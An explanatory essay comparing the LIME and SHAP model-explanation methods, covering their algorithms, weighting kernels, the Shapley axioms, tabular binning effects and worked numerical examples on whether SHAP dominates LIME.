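# Does SHAP dominate LIME as a model-explanation method? The theoretical claims and the empirical comparisons

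## How LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are widely used methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each produces a feature attribution, which gives every input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and presented it as a framework that includes LIME and five other methods. Since then, some have claimed that LIME is a special case of SHAP and that SHAP's explanations are more faithful to the model.

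*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, labels the applicant a likely defaulter. The applicant asks the manager why, but the manager can't answer because the model is a black box, meaning a trained model that people use only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. The applicant wants to know how far their own salary, or an earlier default, pushed this result, more than how the model treats applicants on average. Ribeiro and colleagues give a similar medical example. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who knows nothing about machine learning can then judge whether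 the reasons for the prediction are sensible.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one input

A model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near one particular input, and LIME relies on this. It makes altered copies of the input and fits a surrogate model, usually a linear one, to imitate the original model on those copies. Ribeiro and colleagues call the aim local fidelity, meaning that the surrogate has to match the original model near the input but can be badly wrong elsewhere.

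A text classifier may work on word embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for words) and an image classifier on three colour values per pixel, neither of which means much to a reader. LIME therefore first describes the input as a string of ones and zeros, each showing whether a recognisable piece of the input, such as a word, is present. The original input is all ones. To make an altered copy, LIME randomly picks how many pieces to keep and which ones, sets the rest to zero, and turns the string back into text or an image that the model can process. It records the model's output for the copy, typically the probability of one class, and repeats the process thousands of times.

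Each copy then gets a weight according to its closeness to the original. The weighting kernel, the function that sets these weights, is exponential:

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here x is the original, z the altered copy, D a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images) and σ a width. A copy identical to the original has weight 1. The weight falls towards 0 with distance, quickly if σ is small and slowly if it is large. LIME next looks for the linear model g that minimises

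$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where f(z) is the black box's output on the copy and g(z′) is the surrogate's output on the matching string of ones and zeros. An error on a near copy costs more than the same error on a remote one. There is one further constraint: g may use at most K features, since nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds of terms. Finding the best K exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select K features with the lasso, a regression method that drives small coefficients to zero, and then refit those K by weighted least squares. The resulting coefficients are the explanation. A positive one means that the presence of that piece pushes the output up.

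"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, applies it to a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and scores 94% on held-out data. For one post, LIME's explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject, which exposed a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

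Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two limits of LIME. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will match it, though LIME can report how good the fit was. The choice of pieces also limits what LIME can explain. For example, switching patches of an image on and off cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch.

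The LIME software differs slightly from the paper. According to its documentation, the default surrogate is a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero. By default, the software selects features by adding them one at a time if the user wants six or fewer. Otherwise, it fits a model on all the features and keeps those with the largest weights.

### Altered inputs for text, images and tables

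In a text, a zero removes a word. By default, the software removes every occurrence of that word and makes 5,000 altered copies of the text. In an image, the pieces are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A zero greys out a patch in the paper's version, and the software makes 1,000 copies by default. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to Inception, Google's image network, using a photograph that it labelled as electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), its top three labels. They explained each label separately, with ten superpixels for each. The guitar was acoustic, but the superpixels for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

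Tabular data needs a different method, because an applicant's income cannot be removed the way a word can. By default, LIME divides each numerical column at its quartiles into four bins that each hold a quarter of the training data. As Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, it then creates each altered row by picking a bin at random for every column and drawing a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The binary feature for a column is 1 if the chosen bin is the applicant's own and 0 otherwise. The row's weight depends only on how many columns landed in a different bin. A coefficient therefore applies to a range, such as "income between 1,800 and 2,600", rather than to income as a whole.

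A one stands for any income in the same quarter of the data as the applicant's, and a zero stands for an income in one of the other three. This differs from switching features on and off, because a one doesn't restore the applicant's exact income. Two applicants whose values all fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, while two applicants whose incomes are a few euros apart on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different ones.

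LIME's result is also less local than its name suggests. For a very wide kernel, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for a feature's coefficient becomes the model's average output over altered rows where the feature lies in the applicant's bin, minus its average over those where it lies in another bin. Both averages cover the full range of all the other columns. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) similarly notes that LIME's samples resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one until weighting makes them more local. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that binning breaks the obvious link between LIME's coefficients and the model's gradient (its slope at the input).

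If users turn off binning, LIME draws numerical values from a normal distribution with the column's spread, centred on either the column's mean or the applicant's value, as the user chooses. It then fits the surrogate to the values themselves, so each coefficient is a slope. For categories such as occupation, LIME draws values at their training-data frequencies and marks whether each matches the applicant's. A study that reports LIME results on tabular data without stating these settings omits details that can change the explanation.

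### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together. Suppose Ana and Ben run a market stall. Ana alone would earn 100 euros a day and Ben alone would earn 40, but together they earn 200. If Ana was there first, she added 100 and Ben added another 100. If Ben was there first, he added 40 and Ana added 160. The Shapley value gives each of them the average of what they added in the two orders. Ana gets (100 + 160)/2 = 130 euros and Ben gets (100 + 40)/2 = 70, which adds up to 200.

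The same rule covers larger groups. Chen, Lundberg and Lee, in *Understanding Shapley value explanation algorithms for trees*, describe it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which set S of employees it has. If the full set N has n employees, the share of employee i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the profit that i adds by joining a team S. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With two people, i joins either first or second, and each case has weight 1/2, as in the market stall example. With three, the weights are 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining each colleague alone, and 1/3 for joining last.

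The formula requires the profit of every possible team, and each extra member doubles the number of teams. According to Pelegrina and colleagues, a model with m features requires 2 to the power m evaluations, which is 1,024 for ten features and more than a million for twenty.

### Features as players

SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the money. It also needs a value function, v, which gives the model's output when only some features are known, such as the loan applicant's income and age. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so this output has to be defined. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the known features.

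In practice, the software fills in the unknown features from background data, a set of reference examples such as rows of the training set. It combines the applicant's values for the features in S with a background row's values for the rest, runs the model on the result, and averages the outputs over all background rows. (Researchers disagree about whether the filled-in values should respect correlations between features.) When no features are known, this average is the model's average output over the background data, called the base value. When all features are known, it is the model's actual output for the applicant. The SHAP values divide the difference between these two outputs among the features.

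Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate SHAP with a small medical model. It returns a risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and, after rounding, 0 for everyone else, and the average risk is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, SHAP divides the 60 points above the average between fever and cough. If fever is added first, the expected risk rises from 20 to 40, and adding cough then raises it to 80. Fever adds 20 points in that order and 40 in the other, so its SHAP value is the mean of the two, 30, and cough has the same value.

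A LIME-style linear surrogate can be fitted to the same model using its four possible cases: both symptoms, fever alone, cough alone and neither. If all four count equally, the best fit gives 40 to fever, 40 to cough and an intercept of −20, so the surrogate outputs 60 for this patient, while the model outputs 80. As the kernel narrows until only the nearest cases count, each coefficient rises towards 80. The SHAP value of 30 and the coefficients of 40 and 80 are all correct, but they measure different things. The 30 is one symptom's share of the 60 points by which this patient's predicted risk exceeds the average, the 40 is the average difference a symptom makes over the four cases, and the 80 is how far the predicted risk would fall if this patient lost one symptom and kept the other.

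A SHAP value depends on its background data just as a LIME coefficient depends on its kernel. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model in which being female adds 10 to the output. If women are coded as 1 and men as 0, and the background data is a row of zeros, a man's sex gets an attribution of 0. If the codes are swapped and the model is adjusted to give the same outputs, his sex gets −10. Using column averages as the background data gives the same attribution under both codings. SHAP's documentation allows the whole training set as background data for small problems, and suggests a single reference value or a summary of the data by clusters for larger ones. A refused applicant will see different SHAP values depending on whether the bank uses all past applications or only the successful ones as background data.

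### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP

SHAP refers to both a family of methods and the quantity they compute. SHAP's *API Reference* lists versions for trees, linear models, neural networks and arbitrary functions, along with a wrapper that runs LIME's explainer for tabular data within the SHAP package. The calculation is easiest for a linear model with independent features, where a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the applicant's value minus the average.

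KernelSHAP works with any model and uses mostly the same procedure as LIME. It switches features on and off, queries the model, and fits a weighted linear surrogate. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) write the two methods as one regression problem that differs mainly in the weights. LIME weights samples by their closeness to the input being explained, which requires a judgement about how close is close enough, while KernelSHAP uses a weighting formula that makes the surrogate's coefficients Shapley values. Garreau and von Luxburg also point out that KernelSHAP does not bin features in tabular data, as LIME does.

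KernelSHAP's regression would return the exact Shapley values if it ran through every on-off pattern. From about a dozen features on, it samples patterns instead, so the attributions are estimates. The default number of samples is 2,048 plus twice the number of features. For a model with 20 features, that is 2,088 out of roughly a million patterns. Since version 0.47, the software also keeps only ten features by default, so a model with 30 columns shows at most ten non-zero attributions unless the user changes the setting.

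TreeSHAP works only on decision trees and ensembles of trees, such as random forests. It is not a black-box method, because it needs the splits and leaf values of every tree. The algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues passes down each tree and tracks what proportion of the feature subsets of each size would end in each leaf, instead of running the model on one subset after another. This is much faster and gives exact values without sampling. Those values still depend on how absent features are filled in and which model output is explained. According to SHAP's documentation, TreeSHAP fills in absent features from background data if the user supplies them, and otherwise from counts of how many training examples went down each branch. By default it explains the raw output of the trees, which for a two-class model from XGBoost, a popular package for building tree ensembles, is the log-odds rather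 than the probability.

Deep SHAP explains neural networks by adapting DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares the network's response to an input with its response to a reference input and passes the difference back through the layers. Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small components of the network, where simple formulas exist, and chains them back to the input to approximate Shapley values for the whole network.

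### What it would mean for SHAP to dominate LIME

Strictly speaking, one method dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. People comparing SHAP and LIME tend to have one of five respects in mind, and they often don't say which.

Some people who say SHAP dominates LIME mean that it is more general, because its framework includes LIME as a special case. Others are referring to its theoretical guarantees. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given way of handling absent features, only Shapley values combine three properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions plus the base value add up exactly to the model's output. Consistency means that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every case. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero attribution. The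 claim could also mean that SHAP's explanations are more faithful, meaning that they agree better with what the model does, though researchers have several competing measures of this. It could mean that they are more stable, changing less when someone reruns the method or slightly alters the input. Finally, it could mean that SHAP is more useful to people, so that a loan officer or doctor catches more of a model's errors with SHAP values than with LIME's coefficients.

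An explanation method can succeed in one respect and fail in others. A method that returned the same numbers for every applicant would be perfectly stable but useless. The SHAP values for fever and cough add up as they should, but a doctor who wants to know how much the model's predicted risk would drop without the cough will get a better answer from LIME with a narrow kernel.

The comparison also depends on the version of SHAP. LIME and KernelSHAP have the same access to the model, and both normally rely on sampling, so comparing them mostly tests their weights, binning and handling of absent features. TreeSHAP uses the model's internals, does not sample, and may explain log-odds while LIME explains a probability. If TreeSHAP is more stable than LIME, the reason may be exact calculation on trees rather than the Shapley value. Such a result would not carry over to a neural network, or to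 a bank's model that an outside auditor can only query.

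## Is LIME a special case of SHAP?

LIME is not a special case of SHAP. The reverse is closer to the truth, because KernelSHAP is LIME's regression with one particular set of weights and no penalty on the number of features. The confusion comes largely from the name "SHAP", which Lundberg and Lee use both for a framework that covers a broad class of explanations, including LIME, and for one particular set of numbers, which LIME does not normally produce.

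Lundberg and Lee (2016) made a modest early version of the claim in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a short preprint that predates the name SHAP. They wrote that Shapley values fit the formalism behind LIME and justify one choice of weighting kernel, and they described the examples in the original LIME paper as approximations of Shapley values with a different kernel. They also showed that the approximation can be poor. On a decision tree that used all ten of its input features, LIME's software gave some effects the opposite sign from the Shapley values. On a tree that used only three of 100 features, the effects differed noticeably in size.

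### A class defined by the form of the answer

In the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee define an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation has the form

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

Here M is the number of features, z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if absent, and φᵢ is that feature's attribution. The explanation's output is the constant φ₀ plus the attributions of all the features that are present. Lundberg and Lee place six existing methods in this class: LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (a related method for neural networks), and three earlier methods built on Shapley values. LIME belongs to the class because its surrogate is a linear function of ones and zeros.

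The formula sets the form of an explanation but not its numbers, so even a program that gave each feature a random number would belong to the class. LIME and SHAP both belong to it, but the numbers they give can differ for every feature.

Lundberg and Lee want an explanation to have three properties, and they prove that only Shapley values have all three. LIME therefore lacks at least one of them whenever its coefficients differ from the Shapley values.

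Whether LIME fits the definition also depends on its settings. If the user turns off binning for tabular data, the surrogate is no longer a function of ones and zeros, so LIME doesn't fit.

### The weights that turn LIME's regression into KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee asked which loss, penalty and kernel would make LIME's regression return the Shapley values. Their Theorem 2 gives the answer: keep the squared error, drop the penalty, and weight each on-off pattern by

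$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where |z′| is the number of features present and the term in large brackets is the number of patterns with that many features present. With ten features, a pattern with one feature present gets a weight of 9/(10 × 1 × 9) = 0.1. A pattern with nine present also gets 0.1. A pattern with five present gets 9/(252 × 5 × 5), or about 0.0014, so it counts for a seventieth as much.

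This kernel is strange if you think of LIME as a local method, because it gives a copy that has lost nine of its ten features the same weight as a copy that has lost one. LIME's own kernel falls steadily with distance. If each missing feature halves the weight, a copy with nine features gets 0.5 and a copy with one feature gets 0.002. Changing the width of LIME's kernel changes how fast the weight falls, but no width makes it rise again for the most distant copies.

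Lundberg and Lee give an intuition for why a regression can return Shapley values. A Shapley value is a difference between averages, and least squares finds averages, because the single number that best fits a set of points by squared error is their mean. With the right weights, the regression finds the averages in Shapley's formula.

The formula's denominator is zero for the pattern with no features and the pattern with all of them, so both get infinite weight and the surrogate must match the model exactly on each. This means that φ₀ must equal the model's output with every feature absent and, as local accuracy requires, φ₀ plus all the attributions must equal the model's output for the original input.

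Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) note in *Explaining by Removing* that a weighted fit has the adding-up property only if the weights on the empty and full patterns are infinite, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. LIME's weights never exceed 1, so its surrogate can miss the model's output for the input being explained. In practice, Lundberg and Lee use the two matching conditions to eliminate two of the unknowns before fitting. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) gives a cruder alternative that replaces infinity with a large constant such as one million.

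The mathematics is not in dispute. A conference reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper complained that the proof in the supplement was incomplete, because the accompanying code compared the two calculations on one specific model instead of comparing the general formulas, but later wrote that the pair had dealt with the concerns. Lundberg and Lee also discovered while preparing the paper that Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988.

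Lundberg and Lee present KernelSHAP as a special case of linear LIME, under the heading "Linear LIME + Shapley values". They say that LIME chooses its loss, kernel and penalty heuristically, and that with those choices the regression does not recover the Shapley values.

### A score on which the two methods disagree about the sign

One of Lundberg and Lee's examples shows how much the weights matter. A model gives a patient a sickness score of 5 for fever or cough alone, 2 for both, and 0 for neither. The patient whose score is being explained has both, so the score is 2.

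For SHAP, suppose an absent feature means the patient doesn't have that symptom. If fever is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 5. If it is added second, it lowers the score from 5 to 2. Fever's attribution is the average of +5 and −3, which is +1, and cough's is the same. The base value is 0, so the attributions add up to the patient's score of 2.

Theorem 2 gives the same result. The infinite weights force φ₀ to be 0 and the two attributions to sum to 2. The other two patterns, fever alone and cough alone, have equal weight, and each would be fitted exactly if its attribution were 5. The best fit that still sums to 2 is therefore 1 for each attribution.

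Now take a LIME-style kernel that halves the weight for each missing symptom. The patient's own case has weight 1, each single symptom 0.5, and the case with neither 0.25. The surrogate minimises

$$(\phi_0+\phi_F+\phi_C-2)^2+\tfrac12(\phi_0+\phi_F-5)^2+\tfrac12(\phi_0+\phi_C-5)^2+\tfrac14\phi_0^2$$

where F stands for fever and C for cough. The solution is −1/3 for each symptom, with an intercept of about 3.56. The surrogate therefore gives this patient a score of 2.89, while the model gives 2. SHAP counts fever in favour of a higher score, and the surrogate counts it against.

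Fever adds 5 when there is no cough and subtracts 3 when there is one, and both methods average these two effects. SHAP weights them equally. The LIME-style kernel gives cases with a cough twice the weight of cases without one, because they are closer to this patient, so fever's coefficient is (2/3)(−3) + (1/3)(5) = −1/3. The sign depends on the kernel's width. If each missing symptom multiplied the weight by 0.6 instead of 0.5, both coefficients would be zero, and with an even wider kernel they would be positive.

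The +1 fits the question of how to divide this patient's score of 2 between the two symptoms, starting from a healthy person's score of 0. The −1/3 fits the question of whether, among cases weighted by their similarity to this patient, having a fever goes with a higher or lower score. Neither is much use to a doctor who wants to know what will happen to the score if the fever goes away and the cough stays. It will rise by 3, and LIME's coefficient approaches −3 as the kernel narrows. (Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide up this score, an experiment that belongs with the other studies of human judgement.)

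### What other weights return

Three years after the SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee co-wrote a paper with Covert that describes LIME's regression as the general form. They show that, without a penalty, the regression returns different familiar quantities depending on the kernel, including the Shapley values and the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value is a measure of voting power that averages what a player adds to each possible team of the other players, with all teams weighted equally.

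The table shows these kernels applied to the sickness score and to a loan model that returns 1 if an applicant passes all three checks and 0 otherwise.

| Weights in the regression | What the coefficients are | Sickness score: each symptom | Sickness score: surrogate's output for the patient (model: 2) | Loan model: each check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patterns with at most one feature present | Effect of adding a feature to nothing | +5 | 10 | 0 |
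| All patterns equal | Banzhaf values | +1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Halved for each missing feature | LIME-style coefficients | −0.33 | 2.89 | 0.44 |
| Only patterns with at most one feature missing | Effect of removing one feature | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley kernel | Shapley values | +1 | 2 | 0.33 |

With two features, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are always the same, and only the intercept differs. With three, the values can differ too. The Shapley values divide the approved applicant's score of 1 equally among the three checks, while the Banzhaf values add up to only 0.75. The removal measure gives each check the full 1, because removing any one check's pass would turn the approval into a refusal. Any of these would be a reasonable answer to an applicant who asks which of the three checks mattered.

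The rows of the table differ in how likely the other features are to be present when fever is added. If each of them is present with probability t, we can calculate how much adding fever changes the score on average. As *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out, the Banzhaf value is this average change at t = 1/2, and the Shapley value is its average over all t from 0 to 1. Adding a feature to nothing corresponds to t = 0, removing one from the full set to t = 1, and the LIME-style kernel in the table to t = 2/3. LIME's width therefore sets a single value of t, whereas SHAP averages over all of them.

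Covert and colleagues credit the equal-weights result to Hammer and Holzman (1992) and add their own proof. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) points out that the 1992 result covers only games in which every team scores 0 or 1 and an extra member never lowers the score. The sickness score breaks both conditions, as most models' outputs would. Covert and colleagues' proof and the one in *Kernel Banzhaf* don't require either condition.

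Of these quantities, LIME in ordinary use seems to come closest to the Banzhaf value. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compared LIME's regression with the Banzhaf value for 10, 15, 20 and 25 features. They found almost no difference at the kernel widths they took to be LIME's defaults for images, text and tables. As they narrowed the kernel, LIME approached the effect of removing one feature, although they support this with calculations and don't prove it.

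This is mostly because so many patterns keep about half the superpixels. With 20 superpixels, nearly three-quarters of all on-off patterns keep between 8 and 12. Over that range, the kernel that Lin and colleagues use for images rises only from about 0.58 to 0.82, so most patterns get close to equal weight.

Their calculation counts every pattern once, but LIME doesn't always sample that way. The original version picks the number of pieces first, so nearly empty and nearly full patterns appear far more often than they would if every pattern were equally likely, and this changes the effective weights. The comparison with Banzhaf values is therefore safer as a claim about the regression formula than about every version of the software, but it gives little support to the 2016 description of LIME as an approximation of Shapley values.

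### Differences that go beyond the weights

By 2017 a looser version of the claim was already in circulation. The reviewer who had doubted the proof understood LIME and KernelSHAP to be identical apart from their kernels. On that basis, the reviewer asked why Lundberg and Lee had not simply put LIME's kernel into their own code in order to include LIME in a test on handwritten digits. (The published paper does include LIME there, modified to treat single pixels as features.)

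This is a fair approximation for text and images, provided both methods replace absent features in the same way and neither limits the number of features. It is wrong for tabular data under LIME's default settings.

KernelSHAP combines values from the applicant's row with values from a single background row, so the values it copies at least belong together. LIME draws each column separately. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that even if two columns are highly correlated in the training data, LIME's samples will not reflect that correlation.

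Binning by itself rules out local accuracy. Applicants in the same bins get the same surrogate output, but the model usually gives them different scores, so the surrogate cannot match them all. Swapping the Shapley kernel into default tabular LIME would not fix this, because the regression would still divide up the wrong quantity.

### Formulas for LIME's coefficients

Garreau and von Luxburg made the comparison exact by deriving the limit that default tabular LIME converges to as the number of samples grows. Their result assumes only a bounded model, an applicant inside the range of the bins, and no penalty or feature selection. In the limit, a feature's coefficient is still the difference between averages described earlier for a very wide kernel, except that rows closer to the applicant get more weight.

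With four bins and a very wide kernel, the probability t above is 1/4, because a randomly drawn value lands in the applicant's bin a quarter of the time. With ten columns and LIME's default width, t is only slightly higher, so the default explanation is far from local.

The contrast with SHAP is easiest to see in a linear model, where a column with coefficient λ has a SHAP value of λ times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. LIME's coefficient is

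$$\beta=\lambda\left(\mu_{\text{own}}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\neq\text{own}}\mu_b\right)$$

where p is the number of bins and μ is the mean of the values that LIME draws in a bin. It is λ times the gap between the mean of the applicant's own bin and the average of the other bins' means. The kernel's width drops out entirely.

If a column is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and λ = 1, applicants with values of 1 and 4 get SHAP values of 1 and 4. With four bins, both applicants fall in the bin from 0 to 5, so LIME gives both 3.33. An applicant at −1 gets −1 from SHAP and −3.33 from LIME, so a small step across the bin boundary at 0 changes LIME's coefficient by about 6.7.

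With five bins, the applicant at 1 falls in the middle bin, whose mean is 0. The other four bin means also average 0, so LIME's coefficient is 0 however large λ is. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a ten-column linear model. Moving from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero, although neither the model nor the applicant had changed. They reasonably consider this undesirable. A user who saw only the second explanation would conclude that the model ignored all ten columns.

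For nonlinear models, the kernel's width matters again. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for a model trained on wine data, a coefficient could change sign as the width varied. Their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, analyses a simplified version of LIME. It found that changing one of the method's parameters could make important features disappear from the explanation, and that the surrogate's error at the input is generally not zero, even on average.

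The formulas also imply that default tabular LIME shares two properties with Shapley values. It gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any column that the model doesn't use. If a model is the sum of two others, its LIME coefficients are the sums of theirs. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a similar formula for text and concludes that LIME's explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees.

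### Slopes, rounded ages and dropped features

Turning off binning removes the artefacts of the bin boundaries, but LIME's coefficients then become slopes. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that these slopes give the change in the model's output per standard deviation of the feature, whereas a SHAP value is an amount of output, such as 0.08 of probability.

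In the linear example above, the standard deviation is about 5.8, so LIME would give every applicant a coefficient of about 5.8. SHAP values would run from −10 to 10, with 0 for an applicant at the average. For a linear model, multiplying the LIME coefficient by the number of standard deviations between the applicant and the average gives the SHAP value. Nonlinear models in general have no simple conversion. A bar chart that puts the raw numbers from both methods side by side compares a rate with a quantity.

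Patel also shows that the two methods respond differently to the same change in the data. The test uses a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel did not retrain the forest, but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its bin before giving it to the forest. With three bins of equal width, for example, every age under about 41 becomes 29.2.

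For KernelSHAP, it makes no difference whether the rounding happens before or after splicing. Suppose that an altered row takes its age from a background row in which the person is 52. One can copy the 52 and then round it, or round the background row first and then copy the result, and the forest receives the same row either way. In symbols, with q for the rounding, x for the person, b for the background row and S for the features taken from the person,

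$$q(\text{splice}(x,b,S))=\text{splice}(q(x),q(b),S)$$

Explaining the forest with rounding built in therefore gives exactly the same result as explaining the original forest with both the person's data and the background data rounded. Patel checked this on 12 people under two kinds of binning and found no difference.

The same argument fails for LIME, which draws new ages on the original scale and fits a straight line to them, while the forest's outputs change only from one bin to the next. If the person and the training data are rounded first, LIME draws different ages and fits a different line. In Patel's check, the two sets of coefficients differed by up to 0.016, and the median difference was at most 1.5% of the total attribution. These differences are small, but they show that the methods are not running the same calculation with different weights. A researcher who compares how SHAP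 and LIME react to binning a column is giving them two different problems.

Theorem 2 also requires that there be no penalty, but LIME's default ridge penalty has little effect. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times with 5,000 samples and could not distinguish results with the default penalty from results without one. They had to raise the penalty a thousandfold before the coefficients visibly shrank. Limiting the number of features has a much larger effect. If LIME can show only one symptom for the patient with the sickness score, it has to give −1/3 to fever and 0 to cough, or the reverse, although the model treats the two identically.

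KernelSHAP's software can depart from the theorem in the same way. Patel switched off its built-in feature selection because it can set attributions to zero and stop them from adding up to the model's output. If a user leaves it on, the numbers labelled as SHAP values may not meet the conditions of Lundberg and Lee's proof that the regression returns SHAP values.

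## Do the Shapley axioms make SHAP more faithful?

The Shapley axioms do not by themselves make SHAP more faithful. They determine how SHAP divides a prediction among the features, but someone must first decide what the model outputs when some features are unknown. The axioms also do not show that the resulting numbers match the model's behaviour better than LIME's coefficients do. They do give SHAP guarantees that LIME lacks, and these matter for some uses.

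### Three properties and a theorem

Lundberg and Lee want three properties: local accuracy (the base value and the attributions add up to the output), missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency. All six methods in their framework have missingness, so it does little to distinguish them.

Consistency compares two models, f and f′. Write f(S) for the output of f when only the features in S are known. If

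$$f'(S\cup\{i\})-f'(S)\;\ge\;f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\quad\text{for every }S$$

then feature i's attribution under f′ must be at least as large as under f. Suppose a bank retrains its model, and an earlier default now raises the predicted risk by more than before, whatever else is known about the applicant. The attribution for the default must then not fall.

Theorem 1 in the SHAP paper states that, for a given way of representing absent features, the Shapley value is the only attribution with all three properties. Lundberg and Lee adapted the theorem from a 1985 result in game theory. They conclude that any method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

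The theorem also needs the symmetry condition assumed in the 1985 proof, which gives equal attributions to two features that make the same difference in every case. Lundberg and Lee treat this condition as redundant, but the other conditions also allow a rule that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes. In the earlier medical model, if fever always goes first, this rule gives fever 20 points and cough 40, while the Shapley values are 30 and 30. The rule's attributions still add up, absent features get nothing, and no feature loses credit when its effect grows in every case.

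Adding symmetry fixes the theorem, and the assumption is easy to accept because few people would want an explanation that depends on the order of the columns. It doesn't help LIME, because LIME's regression also treats interchangeable features alike, at least when it doesn't limit the number of features shown.

### The case for SHAP

LIME's user must choose a distance, a kernel width, a penalty and a number of features, or accept the defaults. Lundberg and Lee call such choices heuristic. For the sickness score, widening the kernel changed fever's coefficient from negative to positive, so two analysts could both follow LIME's instructions correctly and tell the same patient opposite things. The Shapley kernel has no width to set. One reviewer of their paper, though critical of much else, counted SHAP's theoretical basis as an advantage over LIME.

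SHAP also accounts for the whole prediction. The surrogate with the halving kernel overestimated the patient's sickness score by 0.89, and its coefficients don't show where the excess came from. With exact SHAP values, a refused applicant can see how the entire gap between their score and the average is divided among the features.

Finally, LIME can give a feature less credit when the model relies on it more. This is easiest to see when LIME limits the number of features. Suppose a model adds 3 points for feature A and 2 for feature B, and the user asks for a one-feature explanation. LIME reports A, with a coefficient of 3. After retraining, the model adds 4 points for A and 5 for B. LIME now reports only B, so anyone using it to check what the retraining changed would wrongly conclude that A had stopped mattering. If absent features score no points, SHAP's attribution for A rises from 3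 to 4.

LIME does not always violate consistency, though. With the halving kernel and no limit on features, each coefficient is a weighted average of the changes that the feature makes in different cases, with no negative weights. If all the changes grow, their average cannot shrink. This version of LIME violates only local accuracy. Scoring each feature by how far the output falls without it also violates only local accuracy, since the scores for the three loan checks add up to 3 instead of 1.

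For these methods, the dispute is about whether attributions have to add up to a total. They do if an applicant wants to know how the total divides among the checks, but not if the applicant wants to know what would happen if one check failed.

### Explanations that satisfy the axioms and still mislead

The same reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper called the claim that SHAP values are a superior form of explanation "contentious", and thought they had chosen examples that favoured SHAP. The reviewer's counterexample was a filter in an image network that outputs a positive number if part of the image matches a pattern well enough and otherwise outputs zero, because a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When the filter outputs zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, because the pattern wasn't there. SHAP may still give positive attributions to the pixels that resemble the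 pattern and negative ones to the rest, even if the image is white noise.

SHAP's attributions can change with the background data even though the Shapley axioms hold in each case. Suppose a filter looks at two pixels, each 0 or 1, and outputs max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both pixels are lit and 0 otherwise. If the background data contain all four possible images equally often, the average output is 0.25. For an image with only the first pixel lit, SHAP gives the lit pixel +0.125 and the dark one −0.375, which together explain why the output is 0.25 below average. These numbers are sensible as an account of that gap, because the lit pixel made an output of 1 more likely and the dark one ruled it out, but they are an odd account of what the filter detected in the image. If the background is a single blank image instead, both attributions are zero.

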